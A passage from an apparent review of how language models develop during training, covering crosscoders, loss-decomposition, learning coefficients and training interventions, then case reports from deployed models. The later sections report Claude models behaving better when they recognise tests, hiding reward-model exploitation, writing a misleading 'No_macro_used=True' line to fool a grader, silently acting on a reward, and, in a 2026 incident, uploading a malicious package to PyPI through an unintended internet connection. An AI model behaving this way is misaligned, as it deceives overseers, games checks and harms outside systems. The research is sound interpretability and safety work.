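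The experiment supports the explanation that until attention connects the answer to the name, the gradient from a wrong answer mostly reaches irrelevant tokens, so the model can't store the fact efficiently. But every fact in this dataset depends on a name, while ordinary text mixes facts with many other things to learn, so a language model trained on such text may never show such a clear plateau.

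### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Features are harder to follow through training than attention heads, because a head stays in the same place in the network while a feature's direction can change. Training a separate SAE at each checkpoint doesn't solve this, because even two SAEs trained on the same activations learn partly different latents. If a latent is missing at one checkpoint, the difference might come from the SAE rather than the model.

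A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It runs the same text through every checkpoint and combines their activations x_c into a single list of latent strengths,

f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc,c x_c + b)

Each checkpoint then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the shared list:

x̂_c = W_dec,c f + b_c

Training minimises

Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σ_i fᵢ ‖dᵢ,c‖

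where dᵢ,c is the direction of latent i at checkpoint c. The second term makes long directions costly, so training shrinks a latent's direction at any checkpoint where the latent is useless. If a latent's directions have lengths 0, 0.9 and 1.1 at three successive checkpoints, the feature probably appeared between the first and the second. If the directions point different ways, the feature has turned.

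In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layer of each of three open models with about a billion parameters. They studied how the models learn to match verbs with subjects, as in "the keys are". The accuracy of one model, Pythia, rose from about 50% to over 90% on this task between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens.

For each latent, they estimated how much removing it would affect the choice of verb at each checkpoint, then divided these effects by their total. These are the resulting shares for some of Pythia's latents:

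| What the latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early on, the model relied more on particular words and word pieces, and later more on grammatical categories. Some of these categories became important after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy had already levelled off. The shares are relative, so a share of 0.99 means that nearly all of a latent's effect came at that checkpoint, not that the effect was large. The researchers compared only three checkpoints, so they can't tell when the preposition latent became important between 4 and 286 billion tokens. They labelled the latents by hand and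 found the early ones harder to interpret.

In BLOOM, a multilingual model, latents from early in training were often specific to one language, while later ones were more often shared by several. For some languages, the overlap with others dipped slightly before rising, and most of the rise was among languages in Latin script. Hindi shared mainly punctuation latents with the others. Its verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, so it may need features that English doesn't have.

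Barez and colleagues report that Ge and others (2026) found a similar order, in which features for surface patterns appear first and more abstract ones later. They also cite Xu and others (2025), who found that a feature's direction keeps drifting after its meaning has settled, before it stabilizes. A probe trained at one checkpoint can therefore fail at another even if the model still represents the same property.

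### Transitions hidden in the average

The bump from induction heads is visible in the overall loss because repetition is common in text. Most abilities affect far fewer tokens, so a sudden drop in loss from one of them can be hidden in a smooth overall curve. Looking at the loss on each example separately can reveal such drops, but one example may depend on several skills, so its curve can be smooth too.

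Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore also split each example's loss by direction in the space of weights. If one stretch of training changes the weights by Δθ, the part of the change in loss due to movement along a direction b is approximately

(b · gradient of the example's loss) × (b · Δθ)

plus a correction for curvature. Suppose the weights move by 0.1 along each of two directions, and the example's gradients along them are −3 and 2. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2. The ordinary curve shows only a drop of 0.1.

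The researchers chose directions in which the loss curved most sharply at various checkpoints, then grouped examples whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction. They first tried this on a small transformer that added three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but not the cases that required carrying a one. Those cases made up at most 51% of any group, compared with up to 97% when the researchers grouped examples by loss changes along each direction.

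The researchers then trained a three-layer model on English Wikipedia. Some groups matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Their losses changed suddenly along one direction while the ordinary loss curve stayed smooth. Of the 26 directions the researchers kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical label. This standard is fairly lenient, since a label could combine two parts of speech and had to cover only 70% of the group. The arithmetic result is stronger because the researchers knew which sums involved carrying. The method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and has so far worked only in small models.

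### Whether the metric creates the jump

A sudden improvement can also come from how researchers score a task. Schaeffer and others (2023) made this argument about "emergent" abilities, which seem to be absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the tokens are independent, steady progress on each token looks like this:

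| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Someone who saw only the second column might think that the model suddenly acquired the ability at around 0.9, although nothing special happened there.

Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some reported cases but not all. Sharp changes also appear in continuous measures, in the losses on individual examples, and inside the network. The in-context learning score, for example, is continuous because it is the difference between two losses and has no threshold for success.

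Researchers also disagree about whether to plot abilities against model size. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes evidence that a model's pretraining loss predicts its abilities better than its number of parameters does. Performance on a hard task can stay at chance until the loss falls to a certain level. An ability that seems to depend on size may therefore be missing from small models because their loss never fell that far. This evidence doesn't show whether a new mechanism forms at that level or an existing one gradually becomes good enough.

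### What repeated runs share

A transition in one run could be an accident of its random seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended five of the smaller Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, to ten runs each. The seed changed the starting weights and the order of the data.

Most runs developed similarly. Their performance began to improve after about 1,000 steps, or two billion tokens, and probes for parts of speech, names and other linguistic properties improved on a similar schedule. The timing fits the formation of induction heads and other circuits, but the researchers didn't look for these circuits in each run.

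Runs with similar accuracy still gave different answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early on and then settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, two runs would agree 25% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on about 62% of them. The researchers suspect that all the models chose the same wrong answers at first, so the early peak probably doesn't show shared knowledge.

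Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in the loss and lower final scores. Simple statistics of the weights, such as their size and spread, became unusual in these runs well before performance fell. A researcher who studied only one run could easily miss such failures, or mistake one for normal development.

Models that perform similarly may have the same mechanism in different places. Biderman and colleagues cite Rivière and Trott (2025), who found that the attention heads most important for distinguishing word senses were in different layers depending on the random seed. Biderman and colleagues also complain that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint, so nobody knows which details would reappear in other models or at other checkpoints.

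### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how much a model's weights can change without making the loss noticeably worse. Unlike a progress measure, it doesn't require researchers to know which algorithm the model has learned.

Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the lowest loss in the area. As ε gets very small, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to

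ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This range has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4.

| Loss | Range of w with loss below 0.01 | Range of w with loss below 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 |

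The curve w⁴ is flatter near its minimum, so its range shrinks more slowly. A lower λ means that more of the nearby settings work about equally well. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If w₂ made no difference to the loss, λ would fall back to 1/2. The coefficient is therefore a bit like a count of the weights the model uses, except that it also allows for weights that matter only slightly.

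Researchers can't directly calculate this volume for a large network, so they estimate λ by making many small random changes to the weights, guided by the gradient, and measuring how the loss changes.

According to Barez and colleagues, Hoogland and others (2025) tracked these estimates of λ as transformers trained and found that changes in them coincided with identifiable stages of development, including stages in which attention heads specialised. This is only a correlation, however, and the theory defines λ at a minimum of the loss, which a model partway through training has usually not reached.

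A single number for the whole network can't show which part changed, so George Wang, Hoogland and others (2025) estimated a separate coefficient for each attention head of a two-layer transformer. Heads with similar functions had coefficients that changed in similar ways over training. Heads with high values tended to memorise common sequences of tokens, while those with low values tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets. The estimates take a lot of compute, and researchers have so far shown these patterns only in toy models.

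### Early warnings after the fact

If a mechanism forms before the behaviour it supports, developers could in principle notice a dangerous ability before it shows up in tests. The recall circuits that formed during the plateau are an encouraging example. Barez and colleagues also cite a study by Chen and others (2024) of models trained to fill in missing words, in which attention to grammatical structure appeared before scores on a grammar test improved.

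However, nearly all such evidence is retrospective. Progress measures come from analyzing a finished mechanism, so someone watching a new run wouldn't yet know what to measure. Even methods that don't start from a known mechanism can depend on data from later in the run. For example, Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded directions along which the average loss rose between the first and last checkpoints, which they could know only after training. Researchers also matched changes in the local learning coefficient to developmental stages after training had ended.

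van der Wal and colleagues show how large the difference can be. They used the weight statistics to divide training into five states, and from the time each 410-million-parameter run spent in each state, they could explain almost all the variation in final performance. Much of that variation came from the two bad runs. When they used only part of each run, they needed at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps for a reliable prediction. By then, there is little training left to save.

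A proper test would require researchers to choose the measure and the warning threshold before a run, then count false alarms as well as successes. Some forecasts of behaviour come closer. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Snell and others (2024) that fine-tunes small models to predict whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. But that method relies on performance rather than a mechanism forming inside the model.

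### What later training keeps

Developers usually continue training a model after pretraining. Depending on what this further training requires, a circuit found in the pretrained model may no longer work the same way.

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on facts about new people, it quickly lost facts about people it had learned about earlier, because the training corrupted associations stored in the MLPs. Kendiukhov describes work on continued pretraining in which a rough circuit for a new fact forms quickly, after which its connections stay mostly the same while the computation becomes more efficient. New facts are easier to add when they relate to something the model has already learned. Fine-tuning can also change how a model generates text.

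Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied a particularly large change of this kind. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides, instead of writing from left to right. Developers had made two such models, Dream and DiffuLLaMA, by continuing to train Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B.

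For each task, the researchers used integrated gradients to select the 1,000 most important connections in the original and converted models. The table gives the approximate number that appear in both sets, calculated from the overlap scores in the study, and the average layer of the important components, weighted by their importance:

| Task | Original model | Connections in both | Average layer before | Average layer after |
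|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | Qwen | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Choosing the right name | LLaMA | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Completing a later year | Qwen | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Completing a later year | LLaMA | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number with given numbers | Qwen | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Reaching a target number with given numbers | LLaMA | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | Qwen | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
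| Filling in a missing phrase | LLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the converted models mostly keep the old computation when the preceding text is enough to find the answer, and reorganise it when the answer depends on the whole sequence. The changes across layers support this fairly well. Computation for the last two tasks moved to much earlier layers in both models, while computation for choosing names moved to slightly later ones.

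The connections themselves support the conclusion less clearly. Qwen kept more of them for filling in a phrase than for choosing a name, and LLaMA kept only about a tenth for completing a year. The comparison also covers only examples that both models got right, about 20% of the total for the number puzzles. The conversion changed the training data, the objective and the way the model reads text at the same time, so the results can't show which of these changes moved the computation.

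## Experiments that alter training

Researchers can investigate why a structure forms, or whether a model needs it, by changing one thing about training and comparing the result with an ordinary run.

Ablating parts of a finished model can't replace experiments that alter training. Suppose an early layer adds 5 to some number and a later layer has learned to subtract 5. Deleting the early layer's contribution throws the number off by 5, although the network would have done just as well with neither operation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, make the more general point that ablation removes a component from a network that was trained with that component in place. Ablation can't show whether the network needed to learn the component at all, or whether a structure was essential early in training and useless later.

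### Smeared keys

An ordinary induction head needs help from an earlier layer, because its keys have to contain the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues removed this requirement by letting each head mix the key at position j with the one before it:

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own s between 0 and 1, which sets how much of each key comes from the current token rather than the previous one. In the sequence A B C A B, with s = 0.25, the key at C is one quarter "C" and three quarters "B". If a full match scores 6, the final "B" query scores 4.5 at C and no more than 1.5 anywhere else. The head therefore puts about 89% of its attention on C, so a single layer is enough to find the token that followed the earlier "B".

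If induction heads cause the sudden gain in in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the gain, and smeared keys should make it appear sooner in deeper models. Both predictions held. This is stronger evidence than the matching timing in ordinary training runs, because the researchers altered the supposed cause and saw the effect change too.

Smeared keys help with anything that depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens, not just induction. Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where other mechanisms may also contribute.

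### Clamping parts of the induction circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, asked why induction heads form so suddenly. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on short sequences. Each sequence showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network had to find the matching image and copy its label. For a long time it only guessed between the two labels, but then its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

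The researchers suspected that several parts had to develop together, like the weights u and v in a deep linear network, where each barely changes while the other is near zero. If the target for the product of u and v is 1 and we hold v at 1 from the start, u grows at a rate of 1 − u, which is fastest at the beginning, so the plateau disappears.

Singh and colleagues did the equivalent with activations. They clamped part of the circuit, which means that they made it behave throughout training as if it already worked perfectly, and let the network learn the rest:

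| What the researchers supplied | What the network still had to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | The first layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
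| The first layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| The first layer and matching | Copying | Smooth |

The sudden change therefore seems to come from three gradual processes that slow each other down. Earlier work had mostly assumed that copying was easy and had focused on how the head finds the right token. Clamping also showed why harder data delays the change. Adding more kinds of character slowed matching but not copying, and adding more labels did the reverse.

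Ablating heads in this same network can give misleading results. Removing any one of the eight second-layer heads had almost no effect, except that removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1%. Yet that head alone could reach 98% accuracy, and so could the other seven together. When the researchers trained networks with only one working second-layer head, every head they tried learned the task, but more slowly than all eight together.

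These experiments used a tiny network and a single task. Clamping also requires researchers to know the circuit in advance, and the rest of a real network wouldn't have a perfect first layer to build on early in training.

### Suppressing syntactic attention

In models trained to fill in missing words, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested whether a model needs this syntactic attention to learn grammar. They trained BERT, a 12-layer model of this type, with an extra term in the loss:

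loss = prediction loss + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers grammatically connected pairs of words, and γ is the highest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ discourages syntactic attention and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. In the grammar test, the model chooses the acceptable sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 0.50.

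| Training | Prediction loss | Language tasks after fine-tuning | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention encouraged | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention suppressed | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. This is too strong, since a model trained to suppress it kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. Grammatically connected words are also often next to each other, so the penalty may have interfered with more than grammar. The experiment does show that syntactic attention helps. Observing ordinary runs would not have revealed this, because the amount of syntactic attention did not correlate with ability across seeds.

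The last row of the table was less expected. Briefly suppressing syntactic attention made the model slightly better, apparently because it could develop another strategy that syntactic attention would have crowded out. The benefit faded with longer training. If the researchers kept the penalty on much beyond step 6,000, when the other strategy appeared, the usual sudden rise in syntactic attention never occurred. Lifting the penalty while the model was adopting the other strategy gave the worst results.

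### Neurons left over from early training

Image classifiers contain neurons that respond mainly to one class, such as a breed of dog. Researchers measure this with a selectivity index,

(m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and m₂ is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for one breed and 1 for everything else scores 0.5.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks rely on selective neurons, which are easy to describe, by adding a penalty on selectivity to the training loss. In one network, test accuracy rose by more than 2%. In another, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and nearly to zero with a drop of about 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested. The penalised networks did not seem to have simply moved the selectivity from single neurons to combinations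 of them.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, then asked why networks learn these neurons at all. In ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training data, then fell over the next few passes in all but the last group of layers. Strongly penalizing selectivity from the start of training lowered the trained network's accuracy, but the same penalty had little effect if it began after the first pass.

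The researchers suggest that the neurons provide a crude shortcut while the network still behaves almost linearly, and that those in the early and middle layers of the finished network are leftovers. The timing supports this, though a network could recover from an early penalty that the researchers switched off after a few passes, and weak penalties made no difference.

These experiments are weak evidence against the claim that most neurons have an understandable function, although Biderman and colleagues cite them as a warning about neurons with a single meaning. Selectivity for a class is a much narrower property than having a single meaning. A curve detector, for example, has one clear meaning but low class selectivity, because it responds to curves in photographs of many classes.

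### Repetition and the timing of attention

Researchers can also change the training data without changing the network. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo et al., 2025) studtied how data affects the time a model needs to learn to attend to the few tokens that matter. In its toy task, only one of T tokens determines the answer. Attention starts out evenly spread, so with 512 tokens the relevant one gets about 0.2% of it and contributes very little to the gradient. The model has to learn something about how to use the token before attending to it helps. After that, attending to the token more and learning how to use it speed each other up.

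In simulations, the length of the initial plateau was roughly proportional to

T√d / B

where d is the number of dimensions of each token and B is how often the relevant token appears in the sequence. Showing it four times therefore cuts the plateau to about a quarter.

The researchers then trained transformers to find a token in a list of pairs and give its partner, a task that requires an induction head. Repeating the relevant token within a sequence made the ability appear up to four times as fast. Using some tokens more often across the whole dataset made it appear up to twice as fast, even when the test contained no repetition. Too much repetition backfired, because the model could then learn to give the most frequent partner instead of looking up the right one.

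Learning time grew with the number of pairs in the sequence raised to the power of 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made learning take almost five times as long. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found a similar relationship in a simplified transformer, where the time grows with the square of the context length.

### The order of tasks

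Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, changed only the order in which a small transformer was trained on two tasks. Given a string of five tokens, the model had to copy either the first or the last one, inferring which from four solved examples. One group of models trained on an even mixture of the tasks throughout. The other started with 90% of one task and moved steadily to an even mixture. All 100 models that started with the uneven mixture learned both tasks, compared with 22 of the 100 trained on the even mixture throughout.

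The two groups also had different circuits. The researchers ablated the second layer's attention in the models that had succeeded:

| Training mixture | Accuracy on copying the first token | Accuracy on copying the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Even throughout | 52% | 43% |
| Mostly copying the last token at first | 2% | 99% |

Models trained on an even mixture used the same attention heads for both tasks. Those given the uneven start relied mainly on the MLP to copy the last token. When Bruijns and colleagues fine-tuned the models to refuse one task and keep doing the other, models with a shared pathway often refused both at first, while the others rarely did. Activation patching showed that the refusals used the pathways the models had already learned for the tasks.

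In a second experiment, models learned to write short profiles that sometimes broke rules, such as "Bob is a builder". In one group, about 40% of the training profiles broke rules throughout, while the other group saw few such profiles at first and many later. After fine-tuning on correct profiles, both groups almost never broke the rules when writing freely. But when a prompt directly triggered a rule, the first group gave more probability than the second to answers that broke it.

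It is unclear whether this carries over to large models. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) also found that small transformers could learn rules one at a time when they failed to learn them together. But attempts to improve large models by ordering their data have mostly had disappointing results. Chen and colleagues suspect that simple early data encourages simple strategies that then hinder later learning. A language model also learns many overlapping skills, and nobody has a list of them to base a training schedule on.

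### Leaving knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested a change to the data at a much larger scale, by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. It then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining, and filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities.

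The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a model with a search tool would need other protection. The result supports the causal claim that the knowledge came from the removed text, but it does not identify where an unfiltered model stores that knowledge.

### Shaping what a model learns

Gradient routing gives developers some control over where a model stores what it learns. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), the developer attaches a mask to some of the training examples. The mask multiplies the gradient by 1 in a chosen region of the network and by 0 elsewhere, so only that region learns from those examples. If the region holds everything the model knows about a dangerous subject, deleting it should remove the knowledge. The study removed a chosen ability from small language models this way, even when only some of the relevant data was labelled.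 Researchers choose the circuit's location before training, so they don't have to find it afterwards, but they do have to know in advance what they will want to remove.

Other methods monitor a model's activations during fine-tuning. *Persona Vectors* (2025) finds a direction for a trait such as sycophancy by comparing average activations on answers that show the trait with those on answers that don't. The study fine-tuned two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on a range of datasets. The shift in a model's activations along a trait's direction correlated with how strongly the model showed that trait after fine-tuning, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97. Shifts along the directions for other traits also correlated with it, at 0.34 to 0.86, so the measure was only partly specific to each trait.

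The study also prevented much of the change by adding the unwanted direction to the activations during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Because the direction is already supplied during training, gradient descent builds less of it into the weights.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) examines how fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, can make models give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after such training, and found that a latent associated with toxic characters became more active. Its activity helped predict which models would misbehave, although the researchers had to see some misaligned models before they knew which latent to watch. Steering with the latent made the behaviour stronger or weaker. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough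 to restore good behaviour.

### The case for putting training first

Biderman and colleagues argue that this kind of work should be central to AI research. They think developers too often let problems arise during pretraining and then patch them, and that the patches are fragile. For example, some models that refuse a harmful request will answer it when it is rephrased in the past tense. They also say most interpretability research has a related weakness, because it describes what a finished model computes without explaining why the model came to compute it.

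One proposal is to measure progress by researchers' ability to predict a property of a model before training ends, change course when a run is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want.

Researchers can use scaling laws to predict loss well, but their predictions of almost everything else are much less accurate. They have had some success with memorisation. They predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text seen late in training, found no such effect at first, and later confirmed it with better methods. But without training a large model, they still can't reliably say which passages it will memorise. They are even further from designing training to produce a chosen result. For example, if a developer wants an image generator to show women in some profession at their real rate, nobody can say what share of the training images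 should show women, and matching the real rate doesn't work.

An obvious objection to these experiments is their cost. Bruijns and colleagues could train 200 copies of a two-layer network, but Chen and colleagues had three seeds for each version of BERT, and no developer will train a leading model dozens of times to isolate one cause. Biderman and colleagues answer that reliable predictions would save money by preventing failed runs. That is a reason to want a theory, but someone would still have to fund the experiments needed to build one. Experiments on fine-tuning are much cheaper, but they can't show how pretraining produced the structures that fine-tuning changes.

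Findings from small training experiments are hard to extend to larger ones. Scaling laws let developers extrapolate loss from small models to large ones, but nobody has a comparable law for predicting whether two tasks will share a circuit. Training the same model for longer was enough to eliminate the benefit of briefly suppressing syntactic attention.

Also, people use one particular model, whereas a theory of training describes what a procedure tends to produce. Runs that differ only in their seed can give different answers to many of the same questions. Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining a single output has "some utility", for instance for product assurance and compliance, but consider it scientifically limited. It can matter a great deal for safety, because if a deployed model has a hidden goal, its developer needs to find it even if no other run would have produced one.

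The two kinds of research also depend on each other. Singh and colleagues could clamp the parts of an induction circuit only because earlier researchers had identified those parts in a trained model. Simon and colleagues, who want a mathematical theory of training, compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They expect their theory to predict averages and other broad quantities, which would leave the details of any one network to interpretability researchers.

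## Case reports from deployed models

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intend. Sonnet was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests, so it might have behaved well only because it noticed them. According to Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Anthropic's researchers addressed this by comparing the activations on prompts like "you're in a test" with those on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracting the difference from Sonnet's activations during the tests. Measured misalignment then rose from 0% to about 8%.

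This case uses only one direction, at the level of features. The intervention shows that the perfect score depended partly on something in that direction. It doesn't show how Sonnet recognises a test, and the direction might also carry something else, such as general caution. The 8% is therefore not an estimate of how often Sonnet misbehaves with real users.

An intervention can also show that a feature has the opposite effect from the one its activity suggests. In Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, some latents were active during overly aggressive actions. Suppressing the ones related to risk made the behaviour worse, so those latents were probably restraining it, though this doesn't explain what caused the actions.

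### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's newer investigations also use activation verbalizers, which are language models trained to describe an activation in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pair a verbalizer with a second model that tries to undo its work. Training the pair, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), goes like this:

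1. Take an activation h from one layer of the model under study, typically about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token's embedding. The verbalizer writes a description of up to a few hundred words.
3. Give only the description to the reconstructor, which produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖², and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error.

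Both parts start as copies of the model under study. Because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, the researchers first train both parts on summaries of the text that produced each activation. The reconstructions explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations after this first stage and 60 to 80% after full training.

This procedure never rewards a description for being true. Anthropic explains that researchers can't check the description directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes. A false statement can even help the reconstructor. For example, on a text about Korean historical records, an NLA wrongly named a chronicle that the text didn't mention, but the name still indicated the right subject.

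A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change an oracle's scores by about 10%. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian could also guess the answer from the question, a hint that an NLA doesn't get.

### Checking the sentences

The verbalizer could pass information to the reconstructor in a code that people can't read. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

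A bigger problem is that NLAs made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. Claims were right more often when they were about the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens rather than appearing once. Deleting true claims also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Researchers can check these patterns only for claims about the text, so they don't know whether the patterns hold for claims about what the model believes or intends.

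Researchers can test a description causally by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6, like the older Haiku model, plans to end a line about a carrot with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Opus's activations. The line then ended in words like "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

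To see whether NLAs can detect when a model suspects it is being tested, the researchers used them to describe 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Opus never mentioned the suspicion. Steering Opus towards or away from its representation of being tested moved the share of flagged transcripts in the expected direction, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it.

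The percentages mean little on their own because they depend on the flagging rule. If each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, the rule would flag about 40% of transcripts. The measure can also miss cases. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of Opus's written reasoning did.

The researchers also tried NLAs on a problem with a known answer. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. AI agents equipped with an NLA could identify this motive without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help them do this. But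 an NLA for a later layer revealed only individual quirks, not the motive behind them, so the choice of layer can determine what an investigation finds.

### Audits before release

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate odd behaviour in Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one test, Opus had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, which could look like deception.

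The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then fell back on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think Opus noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the first part of this account. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. Together, the features and circuit explain where 491 came from, but not why Opus kept quiet about the tool.

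In another case, early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in a different language. In one such prompt, which mentioned vodka, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word appeared. Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, which would teach the model to look for signs of a user's "real" language. They then found such examples in the data. This supports the guess well, because they had used the NLA's descriptions to decide what to look for. Training a model without those examples would be a more direct test.

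The evidence is weaker for a transcript from the training of Mythos Preview. The task forbade macros, but the model used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA's descriptions presented the line as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model's written output never mentioned one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a similar idea on Opus 4.6 in an artificial task. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered Opus with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than when they steered with a random direction. Opus can evidently act on a reward without mentioning it, but the experiment doesn't confirm that Mythos Preview was doing so when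 it wrote the line about macros.

### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Mythos uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. Mythos repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning.

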